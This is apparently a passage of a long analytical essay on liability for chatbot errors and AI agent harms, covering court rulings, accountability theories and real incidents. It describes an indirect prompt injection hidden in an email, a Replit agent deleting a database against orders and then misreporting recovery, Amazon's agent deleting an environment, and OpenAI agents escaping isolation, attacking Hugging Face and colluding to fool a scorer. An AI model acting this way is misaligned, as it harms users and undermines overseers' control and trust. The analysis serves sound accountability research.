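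The company's argument that nobody could find the cause of the answer therefore failed, and nobody had to find the cause. The argument about control is less convincing for other chatbots. A filter can stop a known error, but nobody can write one for every mistake MyCity might make about New York law. The Hamm court's second reason applies better to such mistakes. The court found that, even under the stricter test the company proposed, the company should have expected patients to ask about the doctors' qualifications and the chatbot to invent an answer, and should have prevented this before launch. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

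### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Courts have been much harder on users who had a duty to check. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Steven Schwartz had done the research and asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and Peter LoDuca had signed the brief without reading them. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel imposed a single $5,000 fine on the two lawyers and their firm, with each liable for the full amount.

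Castel saw nothing improper in using an AI tool. He faulted the lawyers for not checking its output and, worse, for continuing to defend the cited decisions after the other side and the court could not find them. The outcome would probably have been milder if the lawyers had admitted the error at once.

Several people can also be involved in submitting invented citations. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a lawyer at one firm used AI tools to write an outline for a brief and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who worked it into the brief without knowing where the citations came from. Nobody at either firm checked them. In May 2025 a court-appointed special master ordered the two firms to pay about 31,100 dollars and declined to penalise any individual lawyer. Bovens noticed that courts often take this option with organisations, although here it was fairly easy to see who had done what.

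These cases are simple because the legal profession had already assigned the duty to check. Whoever signs a brief vouches for it, so a judge doesn't need to know why ChatGPT invented a case or whether OpenAI could have prevented it. Most people who use a chatbot at work have no equally clear rule, so an office worker who forwards a false summary can more plausibly claim that nobody had said whose job it was to check.

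### Blame without credit

Schwartz would have earned little credit if ChatGPT had found six real and useful precedents. Porsdam Mann, Earp, Nyholm and colleagues describe this imbalance between credit and blame in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023). People earn credit for a good result by contributing effort, skill or judgement, and a user who gets a fine essay from a one-line prompt has contributed little of these. But a person can deserve blame just by being careless. So the more of the work a model does, the less credit the user can claim, while the user's blame for publishing something harmful may not fall at all.

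The argument is right about the lazy user, but the imbalance between praise and blame is older than AI. Drivers get no praise for arriving home safely, and someone who forwards a friend's investment tip without reading it gets no credit if the tip is good but is blamed if it is a fraud. Generative AI puts people in this position more often, because they can now put their names to long, competent texts that they barely worked on.

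The imbalance also probably does not hold for every user. Credit and blame both depend on what the person did, and editing can increase both. A historian who spends a week prompting, rejecting drafts and checking each claim against the archives deserves real credit for the result. If a false claim survives, she has less excuse than a casual user if the error was obvious, but more if it was well hidden and she searched properly. Moffatt, by contrast, deserved neither credit nor blame for the chatbot's answer, because he was asking a company about its own rules. The imbalance is greatest for people who contribute little, could easily check the output and publish without doing so.

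Some evidence suggests that ordinary people judge credit and blame separately. Earp and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI-generated content*, asked people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore about users of language models. Participants generally gave users more credit for a good text when the model had been trained on the user's own earlier writing. For harmful texts, the type of model made no significant difference to blame, with a partial exception in China. This fits the argument that personal training makes the style more the user's own but does not change the user's duty to check the text, though it does not show that the participants judged correctly.

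The paper deals with users, but the same imbalance can be unfair between companies. A deployer that advertises its assistant as clever takes credit for the good answers, and some of the defences in the chatbot cases amount to disowning the bad ones. Schneier argues that a company should not be able to choose which of its chatbot's statements to honour.

### Google's summaries and the question of whose words they are

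Users do less to produce a search summary than a chatbot answer, because the summary appears above the results without anyone asking for it. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop publishing false statements about two related publishing companies. Someone had searched for the name of the companies' online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The summary began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices and subscription traps. The system had mixed in information about other companies, and none of the linked pages connected those companies with the publishers.

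German law distinguishes two kinds of responsibility for such an interference, as Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains. A search engine that lists other people's pages is an indirect interferer and has to act only once someone reports an obvious violation. A direct interferer answers for its own statement. The Munich court put Google in the second category, reasoning as follows:

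- The summary had its own wording and structure, and it contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages.
- Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users and was the only party with influence over its algorithms.
- Courts had protected search engines because people cannot use the internet without them, but people can manage without summaries.
- Google could check a summary by comparing it with the pages it was based on, without contacting the owners of those pages.
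- The publishers could not sue those owners, who had never made the false statements, so they would have had little protection if Google did not have to answer either.

Google replied that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court compared the summary to a newspaper headline, for which a publisher is liable even if the full article corrects the impression. It added that a summary would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. The publishers had also complained in early February, first by letter and email and then through Google's online form. Three weeks later Google was still asking for more information.

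The order is an interim injunction. It required no proof that Google was at fault, and it awarded no damages. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google is set to appeal.

Four days later the Berlin court, LG Berlin II, took the opposite view of much the same product. A perfume company had sued because Google's summaries named its trademarks when users asked for cheap imitations. The court held that an ordinary user recognises a summary as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create content of its own. It reasoned that third-party content determined the text and that Google had no decisive influence on it.

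The rulings conflict partly because the law and the facts differed. A company infringes an EU trademark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication, a narrower question than whether it made a false statement. The Berlin summaries also repeated comparisons that appeared on other websites, while the Munich summaries invented a link between companies. But the courts also disagree about what users understand and who controls the text. On control, the Munich court has the better argument where the summary is false, because a claim that no source contains cannot have come from the choice of sources alone. The patent and trademark law firm Grünecker prefers Berlin's approach in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). It argues that search engines have long organised and processed information automatically, so putting that information into sentences should not by itself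 make it theirs.

Vetrugno sees the German courts converging on liability, but does not discuss the Berlin decision, and the other rulings are mixed. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* reports that in September 2025 a Hamburg court barred xAI from spreading a false statement its chatbot Grok had posted about Campact, a German association. In Frankfurt, doctors lost a case against Google over one of its health summaries. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports that the judges left open whether the summaries are Google's own statements.

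American defamation law has so far been more favourable to developers. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the answer falsely accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling money. The journalist soon established that this was untrue and did not publish it. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. It found that, given ChatGPT's warnings, a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, that Walters had not shown fault on OpenAI's part, and that he had suffered no loss. The user's checking helped OpenAI because the journalist was the answer's only known reader and did not believe it. The case would have been much harder if a reader had believed the answer and repeated it on air. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over false claims that he had taken part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, but they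 settled in 2025, so the case resolved no legal question. In Ontario the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over a summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender. Schneier described that case as ongoing in June 2026.

### Whether courts divide the responsibility

These courts usually held one side responsible, either the company that had presented the text to the public or the lawyers who had submitted it to a judge. None divided a loss by percentage among a developer, a deployer and a user, as the jury in the Tesla case did between the company and the driver. Google and xAI had both built the models and published the output, so we can't tell from those cases which role mattered more.

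One reason is that claimants choose whom to sue. A customer knows the airline but may never learn who supplied its software, and courts do not normally look for other companies to hold responsible. Courts also do not need to divide responsibility when deciding who must stop repeating a falsehood. DLA Piper concludes that courts are in effect holding companies strictly liable for what their own chatbots state. That is accurate for the injunctions from Hamm and Munich, which did not depend on fault. It is less certain for damages, because German law usually requires fault. Moffatt, too, formally won because Air Canada had been careless, although the tribunal asked little about what care the airline had taken. The EU's AI Act gives providers and deployers separate duties, but the Munich court held that the Act gave the publishers no claim of their own.

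Schneier defends holding the deployer liable by comparing a chatbot with hired staff. A company that employs writers is liable for their inaccuracies, and it would be odd if replacing them with cheaper software removed that liability. The comparison works well for injured customers, who should not have to investigate the company's suppliers. It works less well for dividing liability between deployer and developer. An employer can train or dismiss a writer, but a small shop cannot retrain a language model and may have accepted terms that leave it with nearly all of the cost. If the developer never pays, it has less reason to make the model more accurate, though it may still fear losing customers.

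Later cases may divide the loss more often. DLA Piper knew of no American decision on a company's misleading chatbot by June 2026, but a 2025 California law would limit the defenses in such a case. It bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but lets them present evidence about foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. A deployer could therefore still blame the chatbot's developer, but it would have to show what each of them contributed to the answer, a question the Hamm court was able to avoid.

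## AI agents, from 2023: why actions are harder to attribute than outputs

In the chatbot cases, a person acted on the output before any loss occurred. Moffatt read the false answer and bought a ticket, and the New York lawyers put the invented decisions into a brief. Courts could ask whether that person should have checked the output. When an agent sends money or deletes a file, it may cause the loss without anyone acting on its output, and the first person to notice the mistake may be the one it harms.

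Researchers described this problem before such agents were in wide use. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, listed four traits that make a system more of an agent, especially in combination:

- Underspecification: it can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so.
- Directness of impact: its actions affect the world without a human stepping in between.
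- Goal-directedness: it behaves as if its makers had built it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another, or predicts far ahead.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. Someone with a search engine types the queries, picks the papers and writes the summary. A more agentic system needs only the topic, and the user does not have to choose the papers and cannot do so. Many factory robots run without an operator but affect only the product they are making, so Chan and colleagues regard them as autonomous but not as agents. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, adopted the same four traits. Developers disclosed a formal safety policy for only 19.4% of the systems in it, so outsiders had no published policy by which to judge the developers of the rest.

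Chan and colleagues chose the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. They also insisted that it "in no way shifts moral responsibility" from humans to machines, and compared those humans to employers, who can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. Much of the later debate is about whether these two positions are compatible. If developers lack full control, someone must determine which humans remain responsible, and for what.

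### A refund run from start to finish

In the earlier example, the shop's agent refunded the wrong person because a lookup tool returned two customers with the same name. A longer run, involving more companies and a thief, shows the other difficulties in attributing an agent's actions.

One morning, the shop's support manager has 60 refund claims waiting and gives the support agent one instruction: clear the queue by noon, and don't bother customers with unnecessary questions. The agent, which runs on an outside developer's language model, plans to read each customer's emails, check the order, decide on the claim and pay. To read the emails, it starts several sub-agents, which are copies of the same model with narrower tasks.

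One of the claims, for the 80-euro headphones, comes from an honest customer who filed it in time. But a thief who has the order number has emailed the shop in the customer's name, giving a new bank account. Below the signature, in white text on a white background, the thief has added a sentence telling any AI system that reads the email that the shop has already verified the new account. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection. The sub-agent reports to the support agent that the account change is verified.

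The support agent could still have asked the customer to confirm. However, it keeps notes between runs, including one from the previous week that refunds under 100 euros need no confirmation. The manager had said this about only one regular customer. The shop's usual payment service is also down that morning, so the agent searches a directory of tools and picks a transfer service that pays instantly and cannot recall a payment. At 11:40 it shows the manager a list of 60 refunds, all marked as verified, above one approval button. The manager clicks it, and all the payments go out within ten seconds. On Thursday the customer writes to ask where the 80 euros are.

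### What each difficulty hides

As in the earlier versions, the shop owes the customer 80 euros. The harder questions are what caused the loss, who is to blame, what explanation the shop can give, and which company should ultimately bear the cost.

The manager's instruction didn't specify the means or mention bank accounts, so nobody at the shop decided that a changed account needs no phone call. This mainly makes it harder to tell who is to blame. Bahidika (2026), in *Agentic Accountability*, would divide responsibility in proportion to control, and gives two examples that resemble the refund run. In the first, a retailer's assistant misreads a request and issues a small refund. Bahidika assigns most of the responsibility to the deployer, which set the limits, some to the developer, and none to the customer. In the second, a personal assistant with access to a bank account follows a vague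 instruction and sends money to the wrong recipient. Bahidika assigns most of the responsibility to the developer, for releasing a system that accepted such access without requiring approval, and the rest to the user. The examples differ in who was best placed to set limits on the agent, and in the refund run that was the shop.

The lack of a human check also makes blame harder to assign, and the manager's click makes this worse because it looks like a check. All 60 lines were marked "verified", so the manager had no reason to examine any one of them more closely. Nguyen and colleagues describe a related condition, nominal responsibility, in which someone is formally responsible for a decision without real authority over it. Here the manager had the authority but not the information. Anyone who reads only the approval record will conclude that the manager made the decision, which puts the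 manager in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

Requiring approval for payments therefore isn't enough. Bahidika sorts actions into four tiers according to how much harm they could do and how easily someone could undo them. The agent may act alone, act and notify a person, act only after approval, or not act at all. Refunds belong in the approval tier, so the shop followed the rule. But reading an email, noting a new account number and switching to another tool would probably each fall into a lower tier, and together they redirected the money. Bahidika calls this "tier laundering" and wants software to check combinations of actions as well as single ones. Three annotators who classified past AI incidents also disagreed about some of the tiers, with agreement scores ranging from 0.58 to 0.77, where 1 is full agreement.

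Delegation obscures the cause. The sub-agent passed on the claim that the account was verified but left out that the claim came from the email itself. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warned that every sub-agent adds a possible point of failure, and noted that there was no method for determining when an agent had created one, which also makes a runaway agent harder to stop. Nguyen and colleagues call this growth in the number of agents recursive diffusion, and argue that a chain of accountability cannot settle while new actors keep joining it. Their argument is too pessimistic for the refund run, because the sub-agents are copies of one model running for one shop. They add causes without adding anyone who could be to blame. The problem of many hands gets worse only when an agent delegates work to another company's agent.

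It is most clearly uncertain who should pay for a mistake when the agent picked the tool during the run. The shop had negotiated a contract with its usual payment service, but its only agreement with the transfer service is whatever terms the agent accepted that morning. It is also harder to explain what happened. As the 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues points out, a tool provider knows only about the requests that reach its own service. The deployer can in principle see the whole run but may choose not to store the records, to protect users' privacy. The transfer service can truthfully say that it received a valid order to pay 80 euros into a valid account. The shop is in a weaker position, because it let the agent choose from the directory. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* cites an audit of ClawHub, a marketplace for agent add-ons, in which more than 90% of the popular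 add-ons failed a security review.

The planted sentence worked because a language model receives instructions and quoted material as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Anyone who opens the email and selects the white text will quickly find the planted sentence, but an investigator who sees only the sub-agent's report will not, because the support agent then seems to have acted sensibly on a verified account. The thief is obviously to blame but probably out of reach, so someone who was at most careless has to bear the loss. The shop or the developer would find it hard to call the attack unforeseeable. The provenance paper cites tests in which such attacks succeeded up to 47% of the time against GPT-4, a model from 2023.

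Part of the cause is the note about refunds under 100 euros, which dates from an earlier week, so Monday's log alone doesn't show why the agent skipped the confirmation. Matthias's argument also becomes somewhat stronger again here, because an agent that writes notes for itself comes close to changing its own rules, even if its model's weights never change. Effects can also build up over much longer periods. Chan and colleagues imagined an agent that screens applicants, interviews them, makes the hiring decision and later rates their work, so that a bias could become entrenched before anyone noticed it.

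The cause is harder to test because an agent's choices, unlike the fraud model's score, vary between runs, and a small early difference can lead to a very different plan. Suppose the shop replays Monday's run 100 times with harmless copies of the email and the tools, and the thief gets the money in 60 of them. If that number falls to almost zero without the white text, the text clearly made a difference. The shop can still establish a cause this way, but it needs hundreds of runs instead of one, each with the same memory, list of tools and outage. Randomness does little to excuse anyone, since a shop that knows its agent sometimes acts on fake emails is to blame for letting it make payments.

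The 60 payments went through too fast for anyone to stop them once they had started, so any blame has to attach to earlier decisions about limits and approvals. That speed need not make the agent's actions harder to explain, however. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) accepts that agents work too fast and on too large a scale for ordinary monitoring, but points out that developers can make them record their own activity automatically and in detail, which human staff do not do. If the shop had kept such a record, it could have had a fuller account of what its agent did on Monday than of what any employee did.

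### Can anyone calculate the shares?

By 2026 some researchers were arguing that responsibility for what agents do cannot be assigned without such records. The provenance paper makes this case most fully. Provenance is a record of which component and which party contributed what to a result. The paper first observes that components can each pass a safety review and still cause harm in combination. In the refund run, the transfer service paid the account it was given and the approval screen displayed the list it received, so testing either one separately would have found nothing wrong.

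The paper then gives a formula. The contribution of a party *p* to a harm *ω* in a run *τ* is

κ = Pr[*ω* | *τ*] − Pr[*ω* | *τ* without *p*'s decisions],

or the amount by which the party's decisions raised the probability of the harm. Each party's share is proportional to κ if it could have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. The test is what a reasonably informed actor in that role would have foreseen, so a company gains nothing by keeping itself ignorant. Institutions such as standards bodies and regulators take whatever the parties' shares do not cover, if they could have closed the gap and failed to.

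This example uses invented numbers for the refund run. The thief got the money in 60% of the replays. That figure would have been 5% if the shop had required a phone call for every changed account, 10% if the developer's model had been better at ignoring hidden text, and 15% if the transfer service had compared the account holder's name with the customer's. Each party's contribution is the reduction its precaution would have made, which is 55 percentage points for the shop, 50 for the developer and 45 for the transfer service. These add up to far more than 60 because any one of the precautions would have prevented most of the losses. When the contributions are scaled to total 100%, the shop bears about 37%, the developer 33% and the transfer service 30%. If the transfer service could not have foreseen the fraud, its share drops to zero and the shop's rises to 52%.

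Logs don't provide that yes-or-no judgement about foresight or determine what to compare with. The choice of comparison affects the result, since the shop's contribution would be different if the alternative were an employee who handled the claims by hand. The formula also fixes only the ratios between the parties and leaves open how much goes to the institutions. The paper concedes some of this. It calls κ a "theoretical anchor" that investigators would have to approximate, and allows for human judgement in setting obligations and weights before deployment. It also addresses the objection that parties with opposing interests will never agree on the weights, arguing that stating the weights openly at least lets people contest them.

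The argument is strongest on what an investigation needs, since nobody could run the replays without the email, the memory note and the list of available tools. The larger claim that provenance is a necessary condition for responsible agents is harder to accept. The Hamm court held Aesthetify liable without knowing what had caused the false answer, and the paper itself says that people can identify the responsible parties even without full provenance. It is therefore often possible to find someone who has to answer for a loss without the records needed to divide it precisely.

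Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that beyond a certain level of autonomy even perfect records would not help. They present a theorem about humans and AI agents that influence one another in a loop. The refund run contains a loop of this sort, because the manager's remark became a note, the note affected the agent's list, and the list led the manager to approve the payments. The theorem sets four conditions for a legitimate division of responsibility:

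- Only those whose actions affected the outcome can have a share.
- No share can be larger than the probability with which its holder could have predicted the outcome.
- At least one share must be more than negligible.
- The shares must add up to one.

Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest such product in the loop. Given some assumptions about how the agents behave, there are outcomes that nobody in the loop could have predicted with a probability above 1 − Λ. In a loop with *n* members, the shares of responsibility for such an outcome add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ), which is less than one when Λ exceeds 1 − 1/*n*. For the manager, the support agent and one sub-agent, this happens when Λ exceeds two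 thirds. If both agents score 0.9 on each measure, Λ is 0.81, no share can exceed 0.19, and at least 43% of the responsibility can't be assigned to anyone in the loop.

The second condition is the weak point. Suppose someone switches on a machine that they know will injure a bystander one time in six, and it does. They could predict the injury with a probability of only one in six, so under this condition they bear at most a sixth of the responsibility, and nobody bears the rest. Yet the case involves no AI, and most people would hold that person fully responsible. Nyholm makes the same point about anyone who knowingly uses dangerous equipment that works at random. The theorem also applies only to outcomes that nobody outside the loop affected. It would not cover the lost refund, because the company that set the permissions and the developer that trained the model both affected it.

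The theorem applies only to systems that split responsibility into individual shares, so it rules out less than its name suggests. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves mention joint and several liability as a precedent for doing without such shares. The provenance paper instead avoids the deadlock by letting institutions take on the remaining responsibility.

Nguyen and colleagues are concerned with the duty to explain. Their framework lists 20 conditions, in nine categories, under which there may be nobody who can fulfil it. Some extend the problem of many hands, and others concern speed, the gradual decay of oversight as a system changes, or companies that profit from the confusion. When they applied the framework to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, they found 17 of the conditions. The count is less alarming than it sounds, because two of the conditions are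 that the AI system is not a legal person and that it cannot understand or learn from consequences as a person would, which are also true of a credit-scoring model.

They also do not regard all 20 conditions as permanent. A company can end confusion about who is in charge by naming someone, while ending others would require new laws or incentives. Accountability is impossible in principle only where the sole candidate is a machine, which cannot experience punishment or remorse. Governance can then only shift responsibility, for example by making a human liable regardless of fault, or prevent the situation by restricting deployment.

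In the refund run, the customer knows the shop and can write to it, so this is not such a case. If an anonymous hobbyist had run the same agent, the customer might have had nobody to ask. The framework describes that situation well, but nothing there links the agent to a person. This is a practical problem, even if nobody can solve it within the existing arrangement.

### The reply that humans made the decisions

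Critics think arguments of this kind misdescribe the machine. An article on AIhub calls it a category error to confuse operational autonomy with moral autonomy. An agent has operational autonomy if it can work without supervision. Moral autonomy, for Kant, is the capacity of rational beings to give themselves moral laws. The article argues that confusing the two lets people deflect responsibility.

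The refund run supports this criticism. Saying that the agent decided to pay the new account leaves out every decision that someone could have made differently. The shop gave the agent access to money and to a directory of tools. Somebody there chose one button for 60 payments, and a memory that no employee reviewed. The manager set the deadline. The developer sold a model for this kind of work although it could mistake an email for an instruction. None of these people could have foreseen the particular theft, but all of them could have foreseen that sort of loss, which Thompson considers enough in the case of executives. The model, the permissions, the instructions and the thief's email explain the agent's decision, and all of them came from humans.

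Nyholm's argument about shared agency reaches a similar conclusion without denying that the machine acts. Nyholm distinguishes several levels of agency. The simplest robot pursues a goal in response to its surroundings, a better one also follows rules, and a supervised one does both under an authority that can stop it. Only a responsible agent can understand criticism and defend its conduct or change it. Small children and automated cars are both at the supervised level. A child who plays while its parents watch acts on its own, but if a parent tells it to rake leaves and supervises the work, the two act together, even if the child does most of the raking. As *Instrumental Robots* reconstructs the argument, Nyholm infers that a supervised machine acts together with its supervisors, and so looks for responsibility among them.

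*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* uses another of Nyholm's examples, a bank robbery, to separate four levels of responsibility. A driver who has a seizure and crashes into the bank, which gives someone else the chance to rob it, is only a cause. A child who thinks the robbery is a game at least acts intentionally. An older child may know that the point is to get money without seeing what is wrong with stealing. The adult supervising the child, like the parent supervising the raking, also understands that stealing is wrong and is fully accountable. According to the paper, the AI agents now anticipated will probably not get beyond the first level. It adds that developers partly determine who has the adult's role, because they decide how much supervision to expect from users and how much to do themselves.

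This reply explains why the shop cannot avoid responsibility by blaming its agent, and why it does not matter much that nobody predicted the theft. The arguments from provenance and autonomy tend to understate both points. But the comparison with the robbery assumes that the supervisor can see what is happening. The manager was more like an adult in charge of 60 children in 60 banks, each of whom reports that everything is fine. The planted sentence does not fit the comparison either, because it is like a stranger giving the child new orders halfway through. The adult is to blame for sending a child who obeys strangers, but the child then commits a different robbery from the one the adult planned.

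It is also unclear which human has the supervising role. Nyholm suggests asking who supervises the machine, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to monitor it and who broadly understands how it works. In the refund case, the manager could start and stop the run, but the agent was partly following the shop's preferences. The developer understood the model best but could not see the shop's emails, and nobody was watching the transfers as they went out. Nyholm leaves open how to weigh such answers, and accepts that a real responsibility gap could arise if humans lost control of a machine altogether.

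de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, argues that worries about gaps therefore remain justified whenever several people are involved who are not obviously working together. The adult and the child at least share a plan. The shop and the developer have a contract, but the transfer service joined the run only because another company's server was down, and it may never learn that its customer was an AI agent. Bahidika would assign any harm that nobody could have foreseen to whoever is best able to insure against it, usually the deployer. That would settle who pays, but it would not make the deployer deserve blame.

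## Agent incidents of 2025 and 2026: what investigators found and who was blamed

The refund run is fictional, but agents did real damage in 2025 and 2026, and four of the incidents are well enough known to compare. Most public information about them comes from interested parties, such as a customer who lost data or the company that built the agent.

### Replit's deleted database

Replit runs a service that lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had been using it for nine days to build an application around a database of executive contacts. He declared a code freeze, meaning that nobody should change the software, and came back to find that the agent had deleted the live, or "production", database. The agent then told him he could not restore it because every version was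 gone. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and it worked, according to posts quoted by LatestLY.

The public evidence consists mostly of Lemkin's own posts, with screenshots of his conversation with the agent. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that the agent admitted to "a catastrophic error in judgment". According to Tom's Hardware, it also wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the damage at 95 out of 100. These apparent confessions are weak evidence, because a language model will usually produce a plausible apology when accused of a mistake, and this one had just given a confident and false answer about the rollback. Its remark about panicking shows little beyond how people write about panic. The list of commands it ran would show what it deleted and when.

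Published accounts disagree about what happened to the data. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes the loss as permanent. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while a press commentary reposted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery. Lemkin's post is the best evidence, since he could see the database himself. The agent's claim also contradicted Replit's own description of the rollback feature, quoted by The Stack, according to which the feature covers database changes. Rollback also returns the agent's conversation to an earlier point, so restoring the data could remove part of the evidence.

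Nobody outside the company seems to have investigated, and there was little to dispute. Lemkin complained that the tool had ignored his orders. Two days after his post, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". Masad offered a refund, and Replit began separating test databases from live ones automatically. It also announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. These remedies amount to an admission that the product's design was inadequate, since Lemkin's freeze was a sentence in a chat and apparently no setting in the software enforced it. In the reposted commentary, some of the blame falls on users who overestimate what such agents can do. That is fair as general advice, but it is not obvious that a customer who explicitly orders an agent not to touch anything has overestimated it by much.

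### Amazon and the word "user"

Amazon took a different position on an incident involving its own coding agent, Kiro. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had let Kiro make changes to a customer-facing system in mid-December. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. The newspaper also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that AWS normally requires.

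Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Someone had wrongly set up a role (the set of permissions an account carries), and Amazon argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual change. It added that the disruption affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it.

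The two sides also disagreed about a second incident. The *Financial Times* article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, quotes Amazon as blaming user error "in both instances" and saying that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. Amazon later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if the second incident was internal to the company, but someone who read only the later one would probably think nothing had happened. AWS wrote an internal report on the December outage and, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, never published it. Outsiders therefore have to weigh the accounts of four anonymous sources against the company's.

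If those sources are right, the outage had two causes and Amazon's statement mentions only one. Kiro could not have deleted the environment if its permissions had been narrower, and would not have done so if it had made a more cautious repair. The broad permissions and the choice of repair therefore both pass the NESS test. "Not AI" makes more sense as a claim about blame, because people set the permissions and only people can be careless. But the comparison with other tools is weak, because an ordinary tool deletes an environment when an engineer tells it to, whereas these engineers had apparently left that choice to Kiro. Amazon also told the newspaper that AI's involvement was a "coincidence", which is hard to accept if the second approval was missing because AWS treated the agent as an extension of the engineer.

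AWS afterwards required a second person to review access to live systems. In The Decoder's view, this is hard to reconcile with a simple case of user error. The change suggests that Amazon saw a weakness in its procedures, but it is limited evidence that the company was at fault, because companies also add safeguards after accidents that were nobody's fault. American courts generally refuse to treat later repairs as proof of negligence, to avoid discouraging companies from making them.

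The "user" was an Amazon employee, and Amazon had also built Kiro and run the system that Kiro changed. So the explanation moves no responsibility out of the company and makes no difference to customers. It protects the reputation of a product that Amazon offers to others, and leaves an unnamed engineer in the moral crumple zone. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), again an AI-generated entry in the incident database, errs toward blaming the tool. It calls Kiro's changes "unauthorized", although even in the newspaper's account the engineers had allowed it to make changes.

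### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Investigators had far better records of the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. Many found ways around both restrictions, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and some private data.

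Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents had carried out the intrusion until three days after that.

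OpenAI then invited two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that had used an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Until then people had assumed that one or two agents were involved, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Of 533 agents already established on the board, more than 90% took part.

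METR inferred from the agents' chains of thought (the text a model writes while it works through a problem) that most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how an automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had got their answers. This differed from the motive The Decoder had reported in July, following OpenAI, which was to steal solutions to the test. METR found that within hours of finding one another, the agents could already produce the expected answers without doing the tasks.

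This conclusion rests on uncertain numbers. METR examined 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and found that about 60% were mainly looking for information about the scorer, while about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. An AI system sorted the agents, and METR did not have time to review the results closely. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, still names looking up solutions as a primary driver, though it also describes the worry about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test contained no such check, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

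Unclear instructions do not explain the attack on Hugging Face, though OpenAI might have blamed them if the agents had only been looking for answers. The instructions told the agents to use one specified flaw for each task, and the agents discussed that limit at length and often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside it. Their training and the tasks explain the attack better. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common in a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had then reinforced them. Many of the tasks were also impossible, which ExploitGym's designers had not intended. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board.

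METR worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board, and estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity there from 7 to 13 July. At least 96 transcripts contained faked results because the agents had been practising ways to deceive the scorer, though all the fakes METR found were small and obvious tests. Messages from before 6 July were lost when OpenAI rebuilt the service that held them. METR did not examine what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, and it could not run the internal model that powered about 95% of the agents.

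The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and far more text than they could read, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had powered the remaining 5% of the attackers. METR reports that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. For example, it did not say explicitly that one agent's disguised change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. METR also could not rule out that the model had lied.

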